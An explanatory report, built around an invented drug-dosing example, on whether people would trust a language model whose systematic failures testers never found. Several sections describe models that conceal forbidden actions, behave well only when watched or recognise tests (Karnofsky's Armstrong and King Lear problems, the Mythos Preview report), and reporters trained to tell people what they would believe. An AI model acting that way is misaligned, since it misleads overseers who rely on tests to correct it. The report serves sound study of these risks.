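# Whether people would trust a language model whose systematic failures no tester has found

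## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a computer program that answers text with text, and developers test each one before releasing it. A test exposes a failure only if someone tries an input that triggers it and then recognises the output as wrong. A model could therefore pass every test and still go wrong each time it receives a certain kind of input. It is an open question whether people would come to trust such a model because testers kept finding no flaws, and a separate question whether that trust would be justified. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) covers both matters among its 18 research challenges. One challenge concerns confounded and biased evaluations, and another includes users' overreliance on the models.

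### A wrong dose that no tester saw

In an invented example, a hospital is considering a model that recommends drug doses. Testers write 10,000 questions about patients, and the pharmacists who check the answers find no errors. One drug has a normal dose of 100 mg. A patient with failing kidneys should get half that, because the body clears the drug more slowly, and so should a patient taking a certain antifungal. The model gets both cases right. A patient with failing kidneys who also takes the antifungal should have the dose halved twice, to 25 mg, but the model halves it only once and recommends 50 mg. The test questions include many patients with failing kidneys and many on the antifungal, but none with both.

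Suppose one patient in 5,000 has both conditions and the hospital asks the model for 50,000 doses a year. Ten patients a year then receive twice the right dose. The error rate is 0.02% over all patients but 100% for patients with both conditions. The wrong answer does not look odd, because 50 mg is correct for anyone with just one of the conditions.

The testers understandably left out a question about the two reductions together, because a human pharmacist who makes each one correctly will very probably combine them correctly. That inference is less safe for a language model, whose abilities may have what Anwar and colleagues call a different "shape" from human ones.

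*Advanced Combinatorial Test Methods for System Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) describes a real fault of this form, in a ventilator that could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. A test with both settings at once could have caught it. Software engineers look for such faults with pairwise testing, which tries every pair of settings at least once. A system with 20 controls and ten settings for each has 10<sup>20</sup> possible combinations, yet fewer than 200 well-chosen tests cover all the pairs. The method works because most software failures depend on one or two factors and nearly all on six or fewer, according to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards institute NIST. But testers need a list of the factors. They have one for a ventilator, but nobody can write down every factor in advance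 for a language model, because it accepts free text, in which a patient's age, the phrasing of the question or the order of the sentences might each make a difference.

### Systematic, scattered and hidden failures

The dosing error is a systematic failure, which is an error that recurs whenever a certain kind of input or situation arises. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), from an international dictionary of electrical engineering, uses the term for failures with a definite cause that only a change in the design, the procedures or something similar can remove. AI researchers often use a statistical criterion instead. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), a systematic failure is a group of inputs that share a feature and on which a system errs significantly more often than it does overall. The dosing error fits both definitions.

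Scattered errors have no common cause. *Do It Right!* (2026), a guide to building language-processing systems, lists new misspellings and highly ambiguous phrases as typical sources. Its example of a systematic failure is a term missing from a system's dictionary, which the system overlooks every time. Adding the term fixes the whole group of errors, so a systematic failure can be easy to correct once someone has found it.

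Asking the same question twice will often expose a scattered error. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six free chatbots between July and September 2025 on three cases of antibiotic dosing in patients with acute kidney injury. Agreement with doses the investigators had drawn from the literature averaged 63% and ranged from 28% to 94% across chatbots. When an investigator closed the browser and entered the same question again, the dose often changed, with an average variation of 50% for the most consistent chatbot and 469% for the least. The models are more than a year old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Repeating the question would not expose the error in the invented case, because the model there gives 50 mg every time.

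A hidden failure is a systematic failure that no tester or user has recognised. It can stay hidden because nobody tries the input that triggers it, or because somebody does and accepts the wrong output. Software testers call the second difficulty the oracle problem. Kuhn and colleagues note that working out the correct result for every test can be almost as complex as building the system. A tired pharmacist who did ask about a patient with both conditions might well accept 50 mg. In one answer that Hambrick and colleagues collected, a chatbot recommended 320–400 mg a day for a 10 kg child, where the literature supported 800–1,200 mg. It presented the figure alongside equations that a hurried reader could find convincing.

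A clean record, then, is a run of tests or uses in which nobody noticed a failure.

### How developers build, test and correct a model

Development starts with pre-training. The developer collects and filters a huge amount of text, and a training program adjusts the model over weeks or months until it predicts such text well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions, far too many for people to check the model's response to each.

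Post-training turns the result into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. Then the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. When the ratings come from people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF can reinforce hidden failures, because training rewards a wrong answer if raters mistake it for a right one.

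Developers then run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. They also do red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model fail. Some release a new version to a small group of users first. After general release, developers use complaints and ratings from users in the next round of training. Human testing means any of these checks in which people choose the inputs, judge the outputs, or both.

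| Stage | Who chooses the input | Who judges the output |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Developers, who gather and filter the text | No person; a program compares each prediction with the text |
| RLHF | Developers, paid workers or users | People who rate or compare answers |
| Benchmarks | Whoever wrote the questions | An answer key, a person or another model |
| Red-teaming | People or programs looking for a failure | People or another model |
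| Ordinary use | Users | Users, if they notice a fault and report it |

Other models now do part of this work. The AI company Anthropic still pays crowd workers to choose between answers and to attack its models, according to its *Claude Opus 5 system card*. But for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) describes about 4,100 simulated sessions that a second AI model reviewed for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as lying and flattery. Somebody had to choose those eight kinds, and the review would not score a kind that nobody had thought of.

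Users report some failures that tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The update had done well on benchmarks and trial users had liked it, but none of the checks required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. But that flaw appeared in ordinary conversations with a very large number of people. The dosing error would affect ten patients a year, and the model's answer would look plausible each time, so users would have much less to report.

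A model's performance in tests can also be a poor guide to its performance in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap". Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, may contribute to the gap by changing how the model behaves.

### Trust, reliance and warrant

Trust is the belief that a system will do what people expect of it, held strongly enough that they stop checking. This definition draws mainly on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. In his example, a person walking on firm ground thinks about other things, but in a muddy field full of gopher holes the same person checks the ground before each step, and so relies on it without trusting it. Many philosophers would not apply the word "trust" to objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes a tradition, following Annette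 Baier, in which trust can be betrayed but mere reliance can only be disappointed, as when an alarm clock breaks. This dispute over the word does not affect the dosing case, where the harm comes from people who have stopped checking.

Reliance is acting on a system's output, whether or not one believes it. Trust can cause reliance, but *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions other causes, including saving time and reducing workload. A nurse with forty patients may give the recommended dose while doubting it. Overreliance is relying on the output more than its accuracy justifies. Automation complacency is people's tendency to check a machine less when it seems to work well.

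Trust is warranted when the available evidence supports as much trust as people have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of "warranted". Trust can be justified, meaning rational given the evidence, or well-grounded, which requires the trusted party to be trustworthy. This report uses the first sense, so trust in a flawed model can be warranted if the evidence was good and people claimed no more than it showed.

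Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, propose a causal criterion under which trust is warranted if a change in the model's actual trustworthiness would change the trust. They also insist on stating the "contract", meaning what exactly people trust the model to do. The dosing case shows why. If someone damaged the model's arithmetic, its test score would fall and so would the hospital's trust, so trust in the model's general competence meets the criterion. But if someone quietly repaired the error with the two conditions, neither the score nor the trust would change. Trust in the model's doses for patients with both conditions therefore fails the criterion, although it rests on the same test.

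Whether people would trust the model and whether they should can come apart, and all four combinations are possible:

- They would, and they should. The hospital trusts the model only to make fewer errors on routine doses than its staff do, a fair comparison has shown that it does, and pharmacists still check patients with several conditions.
- They would, and they should not. The hospital takes 10,000 good answers as proof that the model is safe for every patient and ends the pharmacists' checks.
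- They would not, although they should. Doctors who saw an older program make a mistake refuse to use the new one even for routine doses, where the evidence favours it. Researchers know this reaction as algorithm aversion.
- They would not, and they should not. A pharmacist reads the test questions, sees that hardly any patient in them has more than one condition, and goes on checking every dose.

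### The argument in steps

The worry about hidden failures can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Testers search for a model's failures and find none.
2. People take the empty search as a sign that the model is reliable.
3. They therefore check its answers less and delegate more to it.
4. The search could not have found some of the failures that the model has.
5. So people's trust exceeds what the evidence supports.

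Premises 1 and 4 are about testing, and premises 2 and 3 are about people. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that people don't sufficiently account for premise 4. A hospital could accept all four premises and still not trust the model too much, if it expected some undiscovered errors and kept enough checks in place to account for them.

Premise 1 is an idealisation for a whole model, but it does hold for particular tasks. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 single harmful requests about elections. Longer conversations, with another AI model playing a persistent user, revealed failures that the single requests had not. In those conversations, the model responded appropriately throughout 98% or 99% of the time, depending on the setting.

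Premise 4 makes a stronger claim than the dosing case supports, since one more question would have exposed that error. "Could not" fits better where testers have a shared blind spot, a kind of failure they would all miss for the same reason. If every pharmacist had learned the same mistaken rule for patients with both conditions, ten times as many pharmacists would still have approved the wrong dose. Testers can estimate how much they miss by using planted flaws, which are known faults deliberately put into a system. Kuhn and colleagues cite an experiment on smart-card software in which checks written into the code found up to 90% of the planted faults. Such a figure covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

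There are three views of the argument. The first is that a long and varied record of passed tests is good evidence of reliability, so people who trust a model because of it are reasoning correctly. Defenders of the argument hold that people would trust such a model but should not, because the search could not detect the failures that matter. The third view rejects premise 2 on the grounds that people's trust in a model depends mainly on things other than test results, so a search that found no failures would do little to raise it.

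## The case that a long record of passed tests earns trust

People trust many things they don't understand because those things have performed well. A patient takes a tablet that did well in trials, a passenger boards a type of aircraft that has flown safely for years, and an employer gives more responsibility to someone whose work has been good. Few people would call this irrational. Those who regard a clean record as good evidence of reliability say a language model can earn trust in the same way.

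### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made a medical version of this argument in 2019, when he opposed requiring doctors to use only AI systems whose reasoning they can follow. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. By 2019, they had prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and nobody was sure why it worked.

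Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make recurrence less likely, until trials showed that it didn't. In a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, people at high risk of lung cancer who took the supplements had more cancers and more deaths than those who didn't, although many people had expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. About half of the drugs that reach phase III, the large trials before approval, fail there, even though their developers had reasons to think they would work.

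London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, tested accuracy matters more than explanation, and that always preferring simpler but less accurate systems leads to more deaths. Doctors' judgement is often opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with several illnesses goes beyond what the trials covered, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently.

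A high score does not justify every use of a system, however. London discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and ranked patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average. Fewer of them died because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The ranking was right for patients who would get the usual care, but dangerous as a guide to who could do without it. More tests on similar hospital records would only have confirmed the ranking. London would therefore limit each system to tasks it has been tested on, compare it with standard care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep auditing it afterwards.

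*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may reasonably prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they cannot. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can make a doctor and an AI system more accurate together. London could accept this point, and a trial could measure any such benefit.

### Computational reliabilism

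Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give a more general account of why people may believe the results of a process they cannot inspect. They developed this account, called computational reliabilism, for computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone could check. It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Under computational reliabilism, a person who believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it is justified in doing so.

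Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good as well. If a bad machine makes a good cup by luck, the next one may well be terrible. The two cups taste the same, so a customer needs some other way to tell which machine made them. Goldman's theory does not require the customer to have one, but Durán and Formanek expect researchers to give reasons for thinking that a simulation is reliable. They describe four sources of such reasons:

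- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program computes the mathematical model correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis, in which researchers build models with different structures and see where they agree. Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and the other of populations linked by travel, agreed closely on when infections would peak. The second put the share of people infected 5–10% higher.
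- The history of successes and failures with the methods used.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Formanek do not say how much each source contributes. They also admit that a method used to show that a simulation is reliable must itself be reliable, and they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

A good score is therefore only part of the evidence. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and defines reliability as a propensity to give correct outputs, "not merely a matter of track record". One of his examples is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on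 randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable, because it contained no concept of criminality and no science of what makes people criminals supported it. He looks for evidence of technical performance, sound use of scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by the wider community.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a later statement of the theory, ties reliability to a particular task. It says reliability provides "defeasible reasons" to use an output in acting and deliberating, meaning reasons that new evidence can overturn. Having such reasons is weaker than trusting the model enough to stop checking it. A hospital could have defeasible reasons to use the model's doses and still want a pharmacist to check them.

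### Advisers that earn trust, and faults that developers fix

Some people would extend the argument from diagnosis to advice. Gooen (2025), in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes software that would answer strategic questions, such as which companies should replace their chief executives. In Gooen's view, the software should earn deep trust through consistent, verifiable performance rather than through authority or charisma. Gooen suggests testing it on forecasts, on strategy games such as *Civilization 5*, and on predicting what particular experts would conclude after deliberation. Trust would grow gradually as people learned where the advice was good.

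One reader objected that answers to strategic questions are so hard to test that people might never trust them enough to use them. Gooen agreed that testing is hard, but replied that people should be just as suspicious of most human intellectuals, and that the prominent ones would refuse to be tested. This is a fair point about humans, but it isn't evidence that the software is reliable. An election forecast can be checked against the result, but when a company replaces its chief executive on an adviser's recommendation, nobody finds out how it would have done otherwise. A good record on forecasts may be some evidence that such recommendations are good, but how much depends on whether the two tasks need the same abilities.

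A record can also improve because developers correct the faults that testing reveals. The AI researcher Richard Ngo defended this process against John Wentworth, who argues that training on human feedback (RLHF) makes the remaining faults harder to see. They were debating whether people would survive very advanced AI, but their arguments also apply to ordinary failures. Ngo thinks RLHF fixes some faults and hides others, and that finding and fixing faults succeeds by degrees rather than simply working or failing. In his view, things go well above some threshold of success, which better methods might reach unless it is too high. Finding particular failures early can also help developers invent better methods.

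Suppose a pharmacist notices the dosing model's 50 mg error and developers train the model on the correct dose of 25 mg. The model might learn to combine two reductions for any drug, which would remove similar errors before anyone noticed them. Or it might learn the right answer only for this drug, and its record would look better while the other errors remained. Ngo is right that fixes can correct faults nobody has seen, but this defence depends on how often they do, which only evidence about particular training methods can show.

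### The human alternative

If a hospital decides not to use the model for doses, the alternative is often a person who hasn't been tested on 10,000 questions and may make more mistakes. The same comparison can apply to conduct, since a model that takes over someone's job doesn't need perfect ethics to behave better than that person would.

Suppose pharmacists working alone get one dose in 1,000 wrong, at random. Over 50,000 doses a year, they would make 50 errors. The model makes ten, all in patients with both conditions. A hospital that refused the model because of its hidden failure would have 40 more errors a year. This is the strongest reason to trust a tested model, because it holds even if the model has failures nobody has found.

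Among those ten patients, however, the model gets every one wrong, whereas pharmacists would make an error in that group about once in a hundred years. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, raises this difficulty for computational reliabilism. People can compare the reliability of doctors and machines across a whole population, a local community or patients with a particular disease, and which is more reliable may depend on the level they choose. Hatherley sees no obvious reason to prefer one level. He also reports that claims of machine superiority had usually turned out to be exaggerated. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the problem of choosing a level remains however good they become.

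The average is also a poor guide when many hospitals use the same model. Two hundred hospitals of this size would give 2,000 patients a year the wrong dose, all through the same error. A hospital could have a pharmacist handle patients with several conditions, but only if it suspected that the model made mistakes with these patients, and a record without failures gives it no reason to suspect that.

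### What a record must be like to count

A long record of passed tests can contain very little evidence, because a test counts as evidence against a failure only if the system would probably fail it when the failure exists. Part of the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance software had worked properly on Ariane 4. The software converted a number representing the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format with a maximum value. Ariane 5's different flight path produced a number above that maximum, and the rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch on its first flight. No number of flights on Ariane 4's path would have revealed the fault. The 10,000 dosing questions have the same weakness, because none describes a patient with both conditions.

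Varied tests make this more likely. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable in one place but not in another. Huge numbers of people use language models for all kinds of tasks, which provides some of this variety. But without a full list of the factors that matter, developers cannot tell how much of their range those uses have covered.

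Engineers can partly fill such gaps with theory. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where people understand loads and materials well enough to calculate how a bridge will behave before they build it. Aircraft designers can do much the same. Nobody has a comparable theory for calculating how a language model that has passed one set of questions will answer another kind. Medicines are therefore a closer comparison than aircraft, and trust in a model has to depend more on the tests.

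The tests should also be independent of the system and of each other. Durán points out that developers can produce a high score by choosing convenient data and adjusting a system's settings to fit it. Agreement between the two flu simulations was informative because they had different structures. Two language models that learned from much the same text provide weaker evidence when they agree, as do human judges who share a blind spot.

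The tasks given to language models differ most in whether anyone learns the outcome. A computer can run the code a model writes or check its mathematical proof, so a record on such tasks can be very good evidence. For medical, legal or personal advice, testers often have only an opinion about whether the answer was right. The pharmacists in the dosing case compared the model's answers with their own judgement. A trial of the kind London recommends would have followed the patients, but it would have shown the harm only if it had included enough patients with both conditions.

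Finally, the record has to belong to the system that people are using. A pill's ingredients stay the same from year to year, but developers often change a model. In Hatherley's example, a doctor enters the same information before and after an update and gets two different diagnoses. Copies of one system at two hospitals can also start giving different diagnoses if each hospital updates its own. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT sycophantic shows that an earlier version's record may guarantee little about the next. Developers can test again after every change, but the long experience of ordinary use has to build up again.

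### When one serious error outweighs the record

The philosopher Paul Humphreys doubts that a high success rate is enough to show that a system is reliable, because a single error may be too rare to affect the rate but serious enough that people should stop regarding the system as reliable. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, likewise argue that nobody can assess reliability without considering the ethical stakes and the people who use the system. They add that the assessment usually requires an institution in which people divide the work.

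*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replies that how an error should change people's opinion of a system depends on what caused the error. A serious error that recurs when they run the system again under similar conditions is probably systematic, while one that does not recur may have been bad luck. If a face-recognition system starts to fail because people are wearing masks, its users can suspend their trust until the masks come off or someone adapts the system, without having to conclude that it was never reliable.

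Durán has more difficulty with failures that no check was designed to catch. NarxCare, a system that scores patients for drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because it had counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. Nobody assessing the system had considered pets. Durán calls this a form of ignorance and recommends scientific and public debate about a system's outputs, including closer scrutiny of critical cases. He accepts that his conditions will probably not cover every serious error. The remedies he recommends start only once somebody suspects an output is wrong. The woman had good reason to object to being flagged, but the dosing error might never arouse suspicion.

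## The case that such a model would be trusted and should not be

Some AI safety researchers expect human training and testing to leave a model with errors that arouse no suspicion, such as a wrong dose. Developers remove the failures that people notice and leave the rest, so the model looks better than it is and people trust it with more. Much of this work concerns future systems that might deliberately deceive their developers, but several of its arguments also apply to a model that only makes mistakes.

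### Answers that people would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain how training could produce a model that gives people the answers they already believe. Their example is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera would show if the system carried out a given plan. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted video, and the system searches for plans they would approve. They would approve a plan that let a thief take the diamond but made the camera show it still in place.

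To predict that video correctly, the predictor must contain some information about the tampering. Developers could therefore add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on plans simple enough for people to be sure of the answer:

1. People look at the plan and the video and record what they believe happened.
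2. The reporter answers the same question.
3. A training program measures how far the two answers differ, a quantity called the loss, and adjusts the reporter to reduce it.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this process might produce. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond in that record and reports whether it is inside the vault. The "human simulator" uses only the plan and the video to work out what a person who had seen them would conclude.

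People are right about the simple plans, so both reporters match the recorded answer every time and have the same loss. Their answers differ when a plan is too complicated for people to follow. If the plan involves tampering with the camera, the direct translator outputs that the diamond is gone. The human simulator outputs that it is still there, because a person watching the video would think so. Training on additional simple plans would not help, since both reporters give the same answers on all of them.

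Mistakes in the recorded answers would favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 plans and get ten wrong. The direct translator would answer all 1,000 correctly but score 99%, while the human simulator would reproduce the mistakes and score 100%.

This shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not that it probably would. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and they find it plausible at first sight that truthful answers about simple plans would carry over to complicated ones. They focus on the bad outcome because they want a training method that works even in the worst case.

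The dosing model could go wrong in the same way without any camera or thief. If developers train it on pharmacists' ratings, it might learn to give either the right dose or the dose pharmacists would approve. The two doses are the same wherever the pharmacists are right. But if the pharmacists share a mistaken rule for patients with both conditions, a model that predicts their approval will score higher than one that gives the right dose.

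### Repairing the flaws people can see

Wentworth argued more generally in 2022 that fixing a product until no problems are visible leaves the invisible ones in place. Engineers usually improve a product by building it, looking for problems, fixing them and starting again. Much of this happens without anyone planning it, because customers complain and engineers report bugs. But nobody can fix a problem without first noticing it.

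Suppose a model has 100 flaws and testers can see 80 of them. The developers fix those 80 and test again. Testers now find no flaws, but 20 remain. The model is much better than it was and deserves more trust, but its test results are the same as those of a model with no flaws.

They would also be the same if the repairs had worked better or worse. The repairs might have removed some invisible flaws too, or hidden some visible ones. Wentworth worried in particular that RLHF hides problems, though Ngo replied that it also helps fix them.

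| Effect of the repairs | Visible flaws left | Invisible flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| They remove the 80 visible flaws | 0 | 20 |
| They also remove five invisible flaws | 0 | 15 |
| They remove 70 visible flaws and hide the other ten | 0 | 30 |

The developers know they had to fix 80 flaws before the final test came back clean, and that should make them expect more flaws. A hospital that sees only the finished model and its clean results doesn't have this warning.

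Wentworth gives the example of a person who asks a future model to design a fusion power generator and never thinks to ask whether someone could turn the design into a bomb. Wentworth considers training the model to point out which questions people should ask, but thinks this would fail, partly because people would still have to judge whether its answers were right.

Wentworth thinks relying on this cycle of repairs will almost certainly fail for AI systems at least as capable as people, and says this confidence comes largely from examples and analogies. For ordinary failures, the conclusion depends on how many flaws are invisible. The 20 in the example is invented, and if the real number were one, the model might deserve nearly all the trust it got. Finding the real number would require experiments on what testers miss.

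### Why a good safety test can mislead

Cars are easier to test, according to Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. A manufacturer crashes test cars, and the results are a fairly good guide to real crashes. Drivers can try a new model on quiet roads, where a faulty steering wheel will probably show up. If a fault gets through anyway, the worst case tends to be a handful of accidents followed by a recall. Karnofsky gives four reasons why success in an AI safety test may mean less than this:

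- The Lance Armstrong problem is that a system may have become good at hiding bad behaviour. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times, and an investigation concluded only years after the last win that he had doped throughout his career. If developers change a model's training and then see less deception, the model may deceive people less, or it may deceive them more skilfully or only when they are unlikely to notice.
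- The King Lear problem is that a system may behave well only while people have power over it, as two of Lear's daughters did until he gave them his kingdom. Volkswagen programmed its engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. Regulators could test the cars on the road, but nobody can safely give an AI system a real chance to take power and see what it does.
- The lab mice problem is that the systems available for study may lack the abilities that would make later ones dangerous.
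- The first contact problem is that people have no experience of anything far more capable than themselves, and so cannot prepare for it well.

Karnofsky also borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report on the diamond vault. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has to hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials that the child has designed. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child and some want to steal. All of them can do well in these trials. The child would have trouble even if every applicant were honest, because an eight-year-old cannot tell a good business decision from a bad one.

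The Armstrong and Lear problems apply to models whose behaviour changes when somebody might be watching. They do not affect the dosing model, which recommends 50 mg both in tests and in use. The lab mice problem seemed serious when Karnofsky wrote because there were hardly any clear examples of AI systems deceiving their supervisors. Karnofsky expected it to be temporary, and it has already become smaller. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that early versions of its model Claude Mythos Preview had done things they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal them. This happened in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. Researchers can now study such behaviour directly, but it is so rare that a small test would probably miss it.

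*Truth and Advantage*, a reply to a draft of the essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that deceiving people is a useful way to achieve many goals and that a capable system can keep rediscovering this fact. It compares hiding this fact from an AI system to hiding the shape of the Earth. Developers could train the system on the writings of flat-earthers, but once it had learned about trigonometry, shadows and the positions of two ancient cities, it could work out that the Earth is round. They could not remove trigonometry without ruining the system. Each of these abilities looks harmless in a test, so a record of honest behaviour might end without warning. MIRI admits to giving little defence of the step from discovering truths to exploiting them, and the argument does not show when any particular model would start to deceive people.

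### Better behaviour, wider use and costlier failure

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it predicted that overreliance would grow as models became more capable and more widely used. Mistakes would be harder for the average user to detect and general trust would rise, so users would be less likely to challenge or verify what a model told them.

OpenAI also suggested that people who find a model accurate on subjects they know something about may come to trust it on other subjects, so invented facts could become more dangerous as models become more truthful. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the company's previous model at avoiding false claims about the world. OpenAI's suggestion was a forecast, and experiments are needed to establish whether users check less as errors become rarer.

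In 2026 Anthropic made a similar point about its model Claude Mythos Preview. It described the model as its best-aligned so far on essentially every dimension it could measure, meaning roughly that the model's behaviour came closest to what the company intended. It also said the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. To explain this, Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a beginner but may put clients in greater danger, because people hire the guide for harder climbs and can follow the guide to more dangerous places.

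Anthropic gave three reasons for the higher risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad aim or a dangerous misunderstanding. Its methods are often harder for an average user to follow. And because it can do more useful work on its own, users have an incentive to supervise it less. Anthropic's own staff found Mythos Preview so reliable that they used it widely, often with more access to tools and less human involvement than they had allowed earlier models.

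An invented example shows how a lower error rate can lead to a larger loss. An office gives an older model 10,000 small tasks a year. The model makes a serious error in one task in 1,000, and each error costs $1,000, so the office loses $10,000 a year. A newer model makes a serious error in only one task in 10,000, so the office gives it 50,000 tasks a year, including some important ones, and stops reviewing its work. The number of serious errors falls from ten a year to five, but each now costs $10,000 because more depends on the tasks and nobody catches the errors early. The office now loses $50,000 a year.

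The office may still have made a good decision, since it gets 40,000 more tasks done. But it can weigh that benefit against the harm from the model's failures only if it knows roughly how often they happen and how much harm each one does. If the failures are hidden, the office will count only the benefit.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the model's overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic did not conclude that people should refuse to use the model, but it did urge outside users not to deploy it where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse harm. Anthropic's statement is good evidence that people delegate more to a model that behaves better, but weaker evidence that they delegate too much, because the company knew about the risk and still judged the wider use worthwhile.

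### Whether safety measures postpone a worse failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, take the comparison with climbing further. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her to climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a possible death. They argue that safety measures for AI could have the same effect, given four premises:

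1. A safety failure is certain to occur at some point.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be at the first failure, the worse they should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. The three philosophers present this argument as a puzzle, in which anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable has to say which premise is false. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They do not object to safety measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not grow more dangerous over time.

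The dosing case is similar but much smaller. Suppose an untested version of the model makes so many obvious errors that the first ten hospitals abandon it after a year. By then, the hidden error has affected 100 patients. Now suppose testing removes the obvious errors and 200 hospitals adopt the model. The hidden error then affects 2,000 patients in a year. A fair comparison also has to count the patients whom the obvious errors would have harmed.

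Cappelen and colleagues consider this kind of objection through a story about a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it means the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but it reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. They agree that people should save the village, but reply that AI may be different because the later disasters are not certain, and a small early one might lead people to take precautions that prevent them.

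The easiest premise to doubt is that failure is certain. If a safety measure reduces the chance of a disaster from 50% to 10% but doubles the damage when one occurs, the expected damage still falls by 60%. Cappelen and colleagues argue that safety cannot keep improving fast enough, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people and near-perfect safety requires fine control that causing damage does not. They add that even if safety and danger were evenly matched, chance fluctuations would eventually make danger exceed safety. These are reasons to expect some failures, but they fall well short of showing that a failure on this scale is certain.

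A weaker claim still holds, which is that good test results can delay the discovery of a failure until many more people depend on the system. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures would help even then, just as handles fixed to a rock face make a fall less likely and also give a falling climber something to grab. A hospital takes this kind of measure when it tests the model and also keeps pharmacists checking patients with several conditions.

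### Whether errors cluster

The case against trust assumes that a model's errors are concentrated in areas that testers do not check. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Sanders, however, wrote in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025) that AI errors come at seemingly random times and do not cluster around particular topics. A person who makes one mistake in calculus will probably make others, but a model might be just as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats.

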